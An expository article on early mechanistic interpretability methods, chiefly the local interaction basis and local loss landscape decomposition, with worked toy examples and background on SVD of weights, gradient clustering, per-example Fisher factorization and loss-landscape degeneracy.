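# The Local Interaction Basis and Local Loss Landscape Decomposition: Early Attempts to Find a Network's Mechanisms from Gradients and Weights

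## Neurons, features and mechanisms: the background

The local interaction basis (LIB) and local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) are two methods for breaking a trained neural network into parts that a person could hope to understand. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published LIB in May 2024 and co-wrote the L3D paper of April 2025. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. The field exists because engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody labels them.

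### A network with eight weights

A network small enough to work out on paper has two inputs, two hidden units (neurons) and two outputs. Its weights are the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, here eight of them in two matrices, W₁ and W₂. The network turns an input x into an output y in two steps:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = W₂h

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The vector h is the hidden layer's activation. Activations change from one input to the next, but weights do not. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same formula, with some added constants, for the MLP blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

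Suppose W₁ and W₂ both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). One hidden unit adds the two inputs, and the other subtracts the second input from the first. The input (3, 1) gives the activation (4, 2) and the output (6, 2). With the input (1, 3), the subtracting unit gets −2, which ReLU changes to zero, so the activation is (4, 0) and the output is (4, 4).

A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes, and a gradient collects the derivatives of one quantity with respect to many. If the subtracting unit's activation rises by a tiny amount, the first output rises by that amount and the second falls by it. The table of these rates, with a row for each output and a column for each hidden unit, is the Jacobian of the output layer with respect to the hidden layer. Here it equals W₂ for every input. The Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input depends on the input.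 At (3, 1) it equals W₁, but at (1, 3) ReLU turns the subtracting unit off, so that unit's row is all zeros. LIB uses Jacobians collected over many inputs.

L3D works from gradients with respect to the weights. For the weight that links the subtracting unit to the first output, the derivative of that output is the unit's activation, which is 2 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 3). For (1, 3), the output would still be (4, 4) even if the weight were a million. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take facts like this as a reason to think that networks have separable parts. If a network does not use all its weights on every input, then perhaps different groups of weights serve different inputs. To make "groups of weights" precise, we can list the eight weights in a row. The whole network is then one point in an eight-dimensional parameter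 space, and a candidate part is a vector in that space.

### The same function in other coordinates

We can describe the hidden layer above more simply by replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, u₁ = h₁ + h₂ and u₂ = h₁ − h₂. This loses no information, because h₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 and h₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/2. Now u₁ alone determines the first output and u₂ alone determines the second, so the network has two connections here instead of four, and it still produces the same output for every input.

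This is a change of basis. In general, one can multiply the activation h by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights W₂ by its inverse without changing the result, because (W₂M⁻¹)(Mh) = W₂h. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If the embeddings are multiplied by a random M and the following weights by M⁻¹, the model behaves identically but its axes are completely different. A researcher therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which axes to interpret.

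Some layers have special axes. ReLU, for example, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations just before it would change the function the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. They contrast it with a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, where no operation singles out the axes. Features are directions in a layer's activations that researchers propose as units of what the network represents. A privileged basis makes them more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

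### From neurons to directions

Studying a network one neuron at a time works surprisingly well, up to a point. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, taking their main examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found many neurons with a clear function, such as detecting curves at one orientation. They also discuss neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisations showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate triggers, so the neuron was not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

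Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition. They require that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that intervening on it change the behaviour associated with both. Polysemanticity makes the connections between neurons the hardest part to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads, the larger transformer components that move information between words, are polysemantic too.

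If single neurons are the wrong axes, combinations of neurons may be the right ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to look for them. Run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and find the direction along which they vary most; then find the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on. Formally, the principal components are the vectors p that satisfy

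Cp = λp, where C is the average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ over the inputs.

Here h̄ is the mean activation and λ is the variance along p. PCA ranks directions by variance, not by their influence on the next layer, so it can rank a direction first even if the next layer multiplies it by zero.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix, and so to weights and Jacobians as well as to tables of activations. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

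W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the SVD measures how far the input points along one direction v, multiplies the result by a singular value σ, and outputs it along a direction u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. PCA is SVD applied to a table of activations after subtracting the mean. Applied to a Jacobian, SVD ranks directions by how much a small change along them changes the next layer, which PCA does not measure.

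PCA and SVD return directions at right angles to each other, so in a space with a hundred dimensions they can find at most a hundred. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason why such methods lost ground, because networks may well represent more features than dimensions.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

That possibility is called superposition. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs of opposites. At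 90 per cent, it represented all five, spaced out as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But sparse features are rarely active together, and a ReLU can filter out faint signals. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

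Superposition happens in toy networks, but it is less certain whether it explains the polysemantic neurons of large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in 2026, and they cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assumed, contrary to the superposition hypothesis, that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that researchers had been looking along the wrong axes. They considered this possibility simpler and worth testing.

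Most of the field bet on superposition and took up sparse dictionary learning. The aim is an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than the layer has dimensions, from which a handful of entries suffice to rebuild any given activation. In symbols h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z consists mostly of zeros. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns this: an encoder computes z from h, a decoder multiplies z by D, and training minimises

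‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises the total size of the entries of z, as a stand-in for the number of non-zero entries. Gradient descent can't reduce that number directly because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. SAE directions are often much easier to interpret than neurons, but they lose a good deal of the information in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million directions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

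### Reading activations and splitting weights

PCA, SAEs and LIB all concern the same question: in which coordinates should one read the activations? A good answer gives a list of features. It leaves open how the network got from the features in one layer to those in the next, which is the work of the weights. Sharkey and colleagues put this among the limits of dictionary learning, whose directions interact with the network's mechanisms without being those mechanisms. (A mechanism, here, is a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and that one can describe on its own.)

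We can therefore ask instead how to split the weights into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be stored across neurons in several layers, so no set of axes for a single layer will isolate it. They argue that one vector in parameter space nevertheless implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, and removing the vector leaves the output on all other inputs unchanged.

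There are two serious objections to this approach. First, each part is a vector in parameter space, which is as large as the network itself, so storing a thousand parts naively takes a thousand times the memory. Second, the approach relies on the assumption that real networks have such parts. Bushnaq and colleagues, who are among the approach's main advocates, concede in a footnote of their 2026 paper that one must first accept philosophically that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

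In L3D, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients rather than the values of the weights. As they describe in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, they look for directions in parameter space that strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others. These directions do not have to add up to the original weights.

### The order of events

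In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black examined the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices. In 2023, Michael Matena and Colin Raffel used gradient information computed separately for each input to look for meaningful directions in parameter space. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) followed in May 2024 and built on a theory about degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing its behaviour.

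Braun and colleagues published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, and four of the five had worked on LIB. The L3D paper, by Chrisman and colleagues, is dated April 2, 2025 and discusses APD as an existing method. Two of its three authors had co-written the APD paper. L3D is a parallel branch, not an ancestor of APD. APD's successors were stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Several of these researchers joined the interpretability company Goodfire, whose research page lists SPD under June 28, 2025 and VPD under May 5, 2026.

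### Four tests

A decomposition of a network can be accurate or sparse and still be a poor explanation. As Braun and colleagues observe, a list of what every neuron does is perfectly accurate, but it is far too long and full of polysemantic parts. A large enough dictionary could hold one entry for each input, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. Four tests catch most such failures: whether the parts affect the output, whether only a few of them act or interact at once, whether people can interpret them, and whether changing one part has the predicted effect.

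Ablation tests whether a part of a network affects its output by removing the part, running the network again, and measuring how much performance drops. Removing a direction can have little effect on performance even when the activations vary a lot along it.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity in LIB by edge ablation. They removed interactions between features in adjacent layers, starting with the weakest, and counted how many the network needed to keep a given accuracy. The count depends on an accurate ranking, because an important interaction that looks weak will be removed too early. The corresponding measure for L3D is how well a small share of the learned directions can reconstruct the gradient for an input.

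Interpretability is the least rigorous of the four tests. Someone looks at the inputs on which a part is most active and proposes a description, and a generous reader can find a theme in almost any set of inputs. The test can also reject real parts, since a network may rely on concepts for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility in their definition of a concept.

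A prediction is harder to interpret generously, because the researcher has to commit to it before seeing the result. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes an example from VPD. The researchers had found a piece of a small language model's weights that seemed to recognise the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". If that reading was right, rewriting the piece to output the letter "o" should make the model complete emoticons as shocked faces, and it did. The edit also affected other text, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning does, so tests of this kind need to measure changes in both the intended behaviour and everything else.

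## Singular vectors of weights and factored gradients, 2022 to 2023

Applying SVD to a network's weight matrices takes less compute than other ways of looking for parts in them, because it needs no data or training. Millidge and Black tried this in November 2022 on GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They found many directions that people could easily interpret, but their method did not account for which inputs the network receives. In 2023, two other groups accounted for the inputs by using gradients, which differ between inputs.

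### Reading weight matrices as lists of words

Millidge and Black used SVD to decompose the OV matrices of attention heads, which determine what each head writes into the residual stream, and the MLP matrices that read from and write to that stream. Each of these matrices has the residual stream as its input, output or both, so SVD yields directions in the stream.

GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by taking the dot product of the final state of the residual stream with a vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. Tokens with higher dot products get higher probabilities. Millidge and Black compared singular vectors with the same token vectors and listed the top tokens for each. In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 300 million parameters, one singular vector gave words about writing, and others gave words about recordings, newspapers and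 Twitter. The top singular vector of a matrix usually gave only very common words. The singular vectors of random matrices gave lists with no theme.

To find out how common the readable directions were, Millidge and Black inspected 40 directions in each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. Readable directions were scarce in the early layers and became steadily more common with depth. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found a theme in about 70 to 80 per cent of them. However, GPT-3's labels did not show the decline in readability among later singular vectors that the hand labels had shown, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to give themes to meaningless lists, and a second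 prompt only partly corrected this, so its figure is probably too high.

They also tested the directions by editing the model. One can delete a piece of the SVD by subtracting it from the matrix:

W′ = W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

One head had a direction for fire and another for ice. On a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction left that word with a much lower probability than deleting other directions did. Deleting the ice direction raised the word's probability. However, deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers do similar work.

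The method's main weakness is that it uses only the weights, while a piece's effect also depends on the activations. For an activation h, the strength of piece k is σₖ(vₖ·h). SVD of the weights gives σₖ, but vₖ·h depends on the inputs. If the activations have no component along vₖ, the piece does nothing, however large its singular value.

In the network with eight weights, multiplying the adding unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten is a change of basis that leaves the network's function intact. Yet in the SVD of the new W₂, the subtracting unit's direction has a singular value ten times as large as the adding unit's. In the original W₂, both singular values equal √2, so any two perpendicular directions qualify as singular vectors and SVD does not pick out a particular pair. Readers raised this problem of equal singular values with Millidge and Black, who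 replotted the singular values of an OV matrix and found them reasonably well spaced.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those that theory predicts for random matrices, and treats any departure as a sign of learning. The largest singular values depart from the prediction, as expected, but the paper also reports pronounced departures among the smallest, so examining only the top few dozen directions misses learned structure. Where the departures occur, the singular vectors also overlap considerably with the principal components of the activations. The weights therefore carry some information about the inputs, which weakens the objection above but does not remove it.

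Other researchers have also used singular directions to interpret networks. Davis Brown, who worked on a parallel project with image classifiers, also found the top singular direction less interpretable than the rest. In one classifier, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes. In 2025, *Beyond Components* split attention heads and MLPs into singular directions, treated these as the units of circuits, and tested the approach on a standard task in which the model must identify who receives something. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, argues that SVD of MLP weights should replace sparse autoencoders because it needs no training and stays true to the original weights.

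### Grouping tokens by their gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted inputs instead of splitting weights. They proposed that a language model's abilities consist of discrete skills, which they called quanta, and that larger models do better because they have learned more quanta. To find the skills, they needed a way to tell whether a model was using the same skill on two different tokens.

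Their answer was to compare gradients. For each token they computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights. If the model predicts two tokens using the same internal module, the gradients should be large in the same places and point in similar directions. If it uses different modules, they should hardly overlap. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

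cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖),

which ignores their lengths. Michaud and colleagues computed it for every pair of tokens, converted it to an angle, and used spectral clustering to divide the tokens into a fixed number of groups with similar gradients.

They ran this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens from the test set of The Pile, a large collection of text, and divided them into 400 clusters. They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. They also tried to leave out tokens the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because these were very common and clustered badly.

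Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. One contained numbers that continued a sequence, so its members shared a rule even though the correct tokens differed. In most clusters the correct tokens were identical. Michaud and colleagues inspected these clusters and judged that the tokens usually had a common reason behind them as well, which suggests that the method was not simply sorting by output. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

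Their theory also predicted that plotting cluster size against rank, from largest to smallest, on logarithmic axes would give a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is weak support for the theory, because they had also tested the method on a small network they trained on 500 known subtasks, where it gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 difference between the predicted and measured slopes.

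A more basic problem is that clustering puts each token in exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues called a token monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on several, by analogy with traits and genes. They thought it unrealistic to treat every token as monogenic. When they tracked individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, the loss typically improved at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most tokens depend on several skills. The clusters are also just lists of examples, so they can help researchers locate a mechanism but don't describe how it works.

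### Factoring the Fisher matrix

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, allowed each input to use several parts at once. The name stands for non-negative per-example Fisher factorization. The per-example Fisher matrix describes how sensitive a model's predictions for one input are to changes in its weights. Suppose a model with weights θ gives each possible answer y to an input x a probability p(y|x). Then

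F(x) = Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all answers y and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Its usefulness comes from an approximation that holds for any small change δ to the weights:

KL(old predictions ‖ new predictions) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ.

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If moving the weights along δ does not change the predictions for x, then δᵀF(x)δ is zero.

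For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and answers "yes" with probability p, the logistic function of ax₁ + bx₂. The formula for its Fisher matrix then reduces to F(x) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The only non-zero entry belongs to a for the input (1, 0) and to b for (0, 1), so the matrices show which weight each input uses.

In a real model the full matrix would be far too large to store, since 100 million weights would give 10¹⁶ entries. But F(x) is a sum with one term per answer, and each term needs only a single gradient vector. Matena and Raffel stored these vectors, kept only their largest entries, and scaled all the matrices to the same size so that outliers would not dominate. They then looked for a shared set of vectors gⱼ and coefficients cᵢⱼ such that

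F(xᵢ) ≈ Σ cᵢⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ, with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each gⱼ is a direction in parameter space, which they called a component, and cᵢⱼ measures how much input i depends on it. The coefficients cannot be negative, so components add to an input's sensitivity and cannot cancel one another. For image models, they reduced the computation by keeping only the diagonal of each matrix.

In 2023 Matena and Raffel applied the method to two versions of the language model BERT and to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 256 or 512 components each. They interpreted each component by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients for it, using only inputs that were not used to find it. One BERT model classified whether two questions were duplicates. The top examples for one of its components were pairs that differed only in place, such as questions about the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune. In ResNet-50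 one component was strongest for yellow vehicles and another for striped animals of almost any kind. They also tested a small transformer whose weights came from a compiler called TRACR instead of from training, so they knew its algorithm in advance. Its components corresponded to steps of that algorithm.

Each component is a direction gⱼ in parameter space, so it can be tested by changing the weights. Moving them along gⱼ should disrupt the network's behavior on inputs with a large coefficient for component j and leave its behavior on other inputs mostly unchanged. To make the change more selective, Matena and Raffel first removed gⱼ's overlap with most of the other components.

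Matena and Raffel published fuller results three years later in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2026). They used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks. For each component, they divided the average KL divergence on its top 16 examples by the average on random examples. A ratio of 1 would mean no selectivity.

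| Directions from | Film-review sentiment (SST2) | Question topics (YAT) | User requests (CLINC150) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF on single gradients | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clusters | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

The top examples' Fisher matrices were slightly smaller on average than those of random examples, so the top examples were not simply more fragile. SVD did worst on three of the four tasks, even though Matena and Raffel scored it using the best of three ways of choosing its top examples. Gradient clusters did better than SVD on those three tasks but worse than NPEFF on all four. Matena and Raffel suggest that a cluster's average gradient mixes in other factors that its members happen to share.

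The most selective directions came from a variant of NPEFF that needs less compute because it factors only the gradient for the model's preferred answer. But on the topic task, 95 per cent of its components had top examples that all received the same prediction, compared with 36 per cent for full NPEFF. The variant therefore largely recovers which answer the model gives and misses the weaker influences on other answers. This matters for L3D because Chrisman and colleagues compute its gradients relative to randomly chosen reference outputs.

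Human raters saw a common theme in 78 per cent of the components on the topic task and 90 per cent on trivia, but in at most 3 per cent of random groups of examples. The perturbation ratios, however, show only that the predictions changed, not that they changed in an expected way. Matena and Raffel warn against treating a component as an algorithm based on its top examples.

### Whether the parts make up a network

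Even a perfect list of parts from any of these methods would not show how the parts combine to produce the network's behaviour. In the model with weights a and b, for example, raising a and lowering b by the same amount does not change the output for the input (1, 1), because the two effects cancel. But if the components are a and b separately, NPEFF predicts that the output will change, since its sum has no term for how one component affects another. It could add a component for the combination a + b, but that would list a joint effect as though it were a separate part.

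The components also don't add up to the weights. Replacing gⱼ with −gⱼ leaves gⱼgⱼᵀ unchanged, so gⱼgⱼᵀ doesn't even determine the sign each component would need in a sum. Averaging the gradients in a cluster can give a direction, but the 400 averages need not add up to the weights either. SVD comes closest, because its pieces sum exactly to the matrix. However, it treats each matrix separately, so it doesn't show which piece in one layer feeds which piece in the next, or which pieces across several layers form one mechanism.

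Without such a constraint, it is also hard to determine the number of parts. When Matena and Raffel increased the number of components from 32 to 2,048, the reconstruction error kept falling and components for general behaviours split into more specific ones. Later parameter decomposition methods required the parts to sum to the original weights, a property called faithfulness. LIB was an attempt to connect the parts of one layer to those of the next.

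## Loss-landscape degeneracy and the interaction basis

The theory behind LIB appeared in a companion paper by many of the same researchers, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). They argue that training favours networks with a lot of degeneracy, or freedom to change the weights without changing the behaviour. They also argue that this freedom hides the computation, because someone reading the weights or activations can't tell which details matter. They conclude that a representation that stays the same under all such changes should be easier to interpret.

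Researchers already allow for degeneracy that comes from a network's architecture. In an attention head, the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so infinitely many pairs give the same head. Researchers can analyze the product instead, as Millidge and Black did with their OV matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues expected further degeneracy that depends on what a network has learned.

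### Why training might favour broad basins

In the loss landscape, the loss is the height above each point in parameter space, and training moves downhill into a basin. Degenerate solutions lie in broad basins, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) gives a way to measure this breadth. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover deep neural networks.

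Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is less than ε above its minimum. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks along with ε:

λ = lim ε · d log V(ε)/dε, as ε → 0.

If V(ε) is proportional to a power of ε, then λ is that power. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. Adding a second weight that doesn't affect the loss multiplies V(ε) by a constant and leaves λ at ½. If N_free of a network's N weights don't affect the loss and the rest each contribute a squared term, then λ = (N − N_free)/2, so 2λ is the number of weights that matter. This count need not be a whole number. With loss w⁴, the basin is flatter at the bottom and λ is ¼, so the weight counts as half a parameter.

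SLT predicts that learning favours solutions with low λ and that these generalise better. The reasoning is about a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on the data. A broad basin contains more good settings than a narrow one, so it ends up with more of the probability. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill. A defender of the theory, replying to *My criticism of singular learning theory*, had to assume that the two kinds of learning are somehow related.

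Later work gives the premise some indirect support. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that adding surplus weights puts more of the best solutions near typical starting points, where training can reach them. They say only that this may be linked to a preference for simple solutions. Liam Carroll describes work with Jesse Hoogland and others on how models acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. By probing the local geometry of the loss landscape, they found discrete, interpretable stages of learning. The geometry seems to reflect what a network has learned, but neither result shows that gradient descent prefers the more degenerate of two equally good solutions.

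### Behavioral loss and the effective parameter count

Bushnaq and colleagues could not use λ as it stood. Two networks can have the same average loss and make their mistakes on different inputs, so a basin of equal loss may contain different functions. The coefficient is also well defined only at a minimum, and engineers often stop training before reaching one. To solve both problems, they replaced the training loss with a behavioral loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the network under study:

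L_B(θ) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Here θ* stands for the weights of the original network and θ for any other setting of them. Nobody trains on this loss. It is zero at θ*, so the original network is always at a minimum, even if its training stopped early. At any other setting, the loss is zero only if the outputs match the original network's on every training input.

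The third problem was the limit ε → 0, which counts only exact degeneracy. Trained networks contain leftover noise, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition that improved when researchers removed some of its parts. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds a more general warning. SLT's formulas hold in the limit of infinite data, and in systems with as many dimensions as a neural network their errors on finite data could be enormous. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept ε at a chosen size, which sets how large a difference in behaviour to ignore, and defined the effective parameter count as

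N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε),

where λ_B(ε) is the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss at that ε.

The paper shows why the scale matters with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is c⁴, or 0.0001. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently a slip.) If ε is well above 0.0001, the w⁴ term dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter. If ε is far smaller, the squared term dominates and the weight counts as a whole parameter. How to choose ε remains an open problem. One suggestion is to train several networks on the same task from different random starts and use the variation between them.

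These definitions weaken the link to the first premise. Matching a network's outputs is stricter than matching its average loss, so λ_B is at least as large as the ordinary λ. Training could therefore favour a low λ, as SLT predicts, and still produce a network with a high effective parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that SLT's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss and would need to be generalised to cover real networks.

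### Where the free directions come from

Near θ*, the curvature of the behavioral loss depends on the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small change to the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, to first order, if it is orthogonal to these gradients for every output and every training input. Such changes exist when the gradients are linearly dependent. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) had already traced flat regions to this dependence, and *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) had connected it to features.

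The chain rule shows where the dependence can arise inside a network. Let the weight W_ij carry activation h_j into unit i of the next layer, so that the unit's total input is p_i = Σ_j W_ij h_j. Then for any output y,

∂y/∂W_ij = (∂y/∂p_i) · h_j.

The first factor is the gradient of the output with respect to unit i, and the second is the activation from the layer below. Linear dependence in either makes the weight gradients linearly dependent.

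The simplest case is two activations that are always equal. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies h₁ by 5 and h₂ by −2. Since h₁ = h₂, it receives 3h₁. Raising the first weight by any amount t and lowering the second by t gives

(5 + t)h₁ + (−2 − t)h₂ = 3h₁,

so weights of 1,003 and −1,000 would do as well. The same trick works separately for every unit in the next layer. If there are 100 of them, this one equality creates 100 free directions. Any other linear relation among the activations does the same, and an approximate relation counts if the leftover activity is small compared with √ε.

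h₁ and h₂ may be equal only on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that engineers commonly use weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. Among pairs of weights that add up to 3, this penalty is smallest for 1.5 and 1.5. With those weights, if h₁ and h₂ differ on some new input, the unit responds only to their sum.

Suppose instead that the gradients passed back to two units are always equal, as in y = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂) when both units are on for every training input. Lowering a weight into p₂ and raising the matching weight into p₁ by the same amount leaves y unchanged, and there is one such direction for each activation in the layer below. This freedom is more limited than the freedom from equal activations, where the changes cancel however far the weights move. Gradients depend on the weights, and here a large enough change would turn the second unit off.

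The remaining source of degeneracy is ReLU neurons that turn on for exactly the same inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronized. When two such neurons are on, ReLU leaves both unchanged, so together they act like a linear layer with a single switch. Replacing the second neuron's incoming weights with the sum of both neurons' incoming weights changes the activations from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁ + h₂), and the next layer can recover h₂ by subtraction. A neuron that isn't synchronized with any other allows only rescaling, which is one free direction. A block of k synchronized neurons allows k² free directions, so ten synchronized neurons give 100, compared with ten for ten unsynchronized neurons. The count is lower if the block's inputs are linearly dependent. Attention heads that attend to the same positions on every input have a similar freedom.

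Bushnaq and colleagues call these three sources a starting point and do not expect them to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

### What the interaction basis removes

The interaction basis is a set of coordinates for each layer's activations. The method first finds the principal directions of the activations, drops any along which they are always zero, and rescales the rest to the same average size. If h₁ and h₂ are always equal, their difference is always zero, so this step drops it. The method then rotates the remaining coordinates to line up with the directions that most affect the final output and drops those that have no effect. The rotation cannot undo the first step because every remaining direction has the same average size. LIB uses the same steps but measures the effect on the next layer instead of the final output.

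Treating activations and gradients separately in this way requires two assumptions, both of which Bushnaq and colleagues call strong. The first is that activations and gradients are independent over the data, so each can be averaged separately. The second is that the way changes in different layers combine can be ignored. The independence assumption fails, for example, if a neuron is active only on inputs where the gradients passed back to the next layer are zero. The product of gradient and activation is then zero on every input, so the neuron's outgoing weights are free. But if the output responds to the neuron on other inputs, where it is inactive, both averages are positive and the basis keeps a direction that it should drop.

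The interaction basis does not look for synchronized neurons or use the freedom to mix them to remove connections. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that no invertible linear change to the activations, including this mixing, affects the basis, apart from reflections and ties between equally important directions. They give a separate construction for removing connections. It handles synchronized neurons and dependent activations but not dependent gradients, so neither method covers all three sources. In the example with weights 5 and −2, the construction would change the weights to 3 and 0, disconnecting the second neuron. They prove that it removes at least one connection for each free direction from the two sources it handles. It is awkward to use when the dependence is only approximate, so it serves mainly as evidence that removing degeneracy makes a network sparser.

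### Modules and free directions

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that degeneracy favours modular networks, whose parts interact only weakly. The argument depends on whether free directions interfere with one another. If the loss does not depend on w₁ or w₂, both can change at once and the effective parameter count is 0. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero without raising the loss, but not both, so the settings with zero loss form a cross instead of a plane. The effective parameter count is then 1, even though each direction is free on its own.

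Free directions in two modules that share no variables cannot interfere, so their degeneracies simply add up. Suppose the first module now passes some of its activations to the second. Only changes that leave those activations alone are guaranteed not to interfere with changes in the second module, so each connection removes some freedom. A rough calculation in the paper gives the cost of a connection of strength w between √ε and 1 as

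cost = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) × (cost of a connection of strength 1).

If ε is 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 counts half as much as one of strength 1, and a connection of strength 0.01 adds nothing. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore count as much as one of strength 1, though their strengths add up to only 0.2. This suggests finding modules by first choosing coordinates and then dividing the interaction graph, whose nodes are features, into groups. The division should minimize the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between groups, measured relative to √ε.

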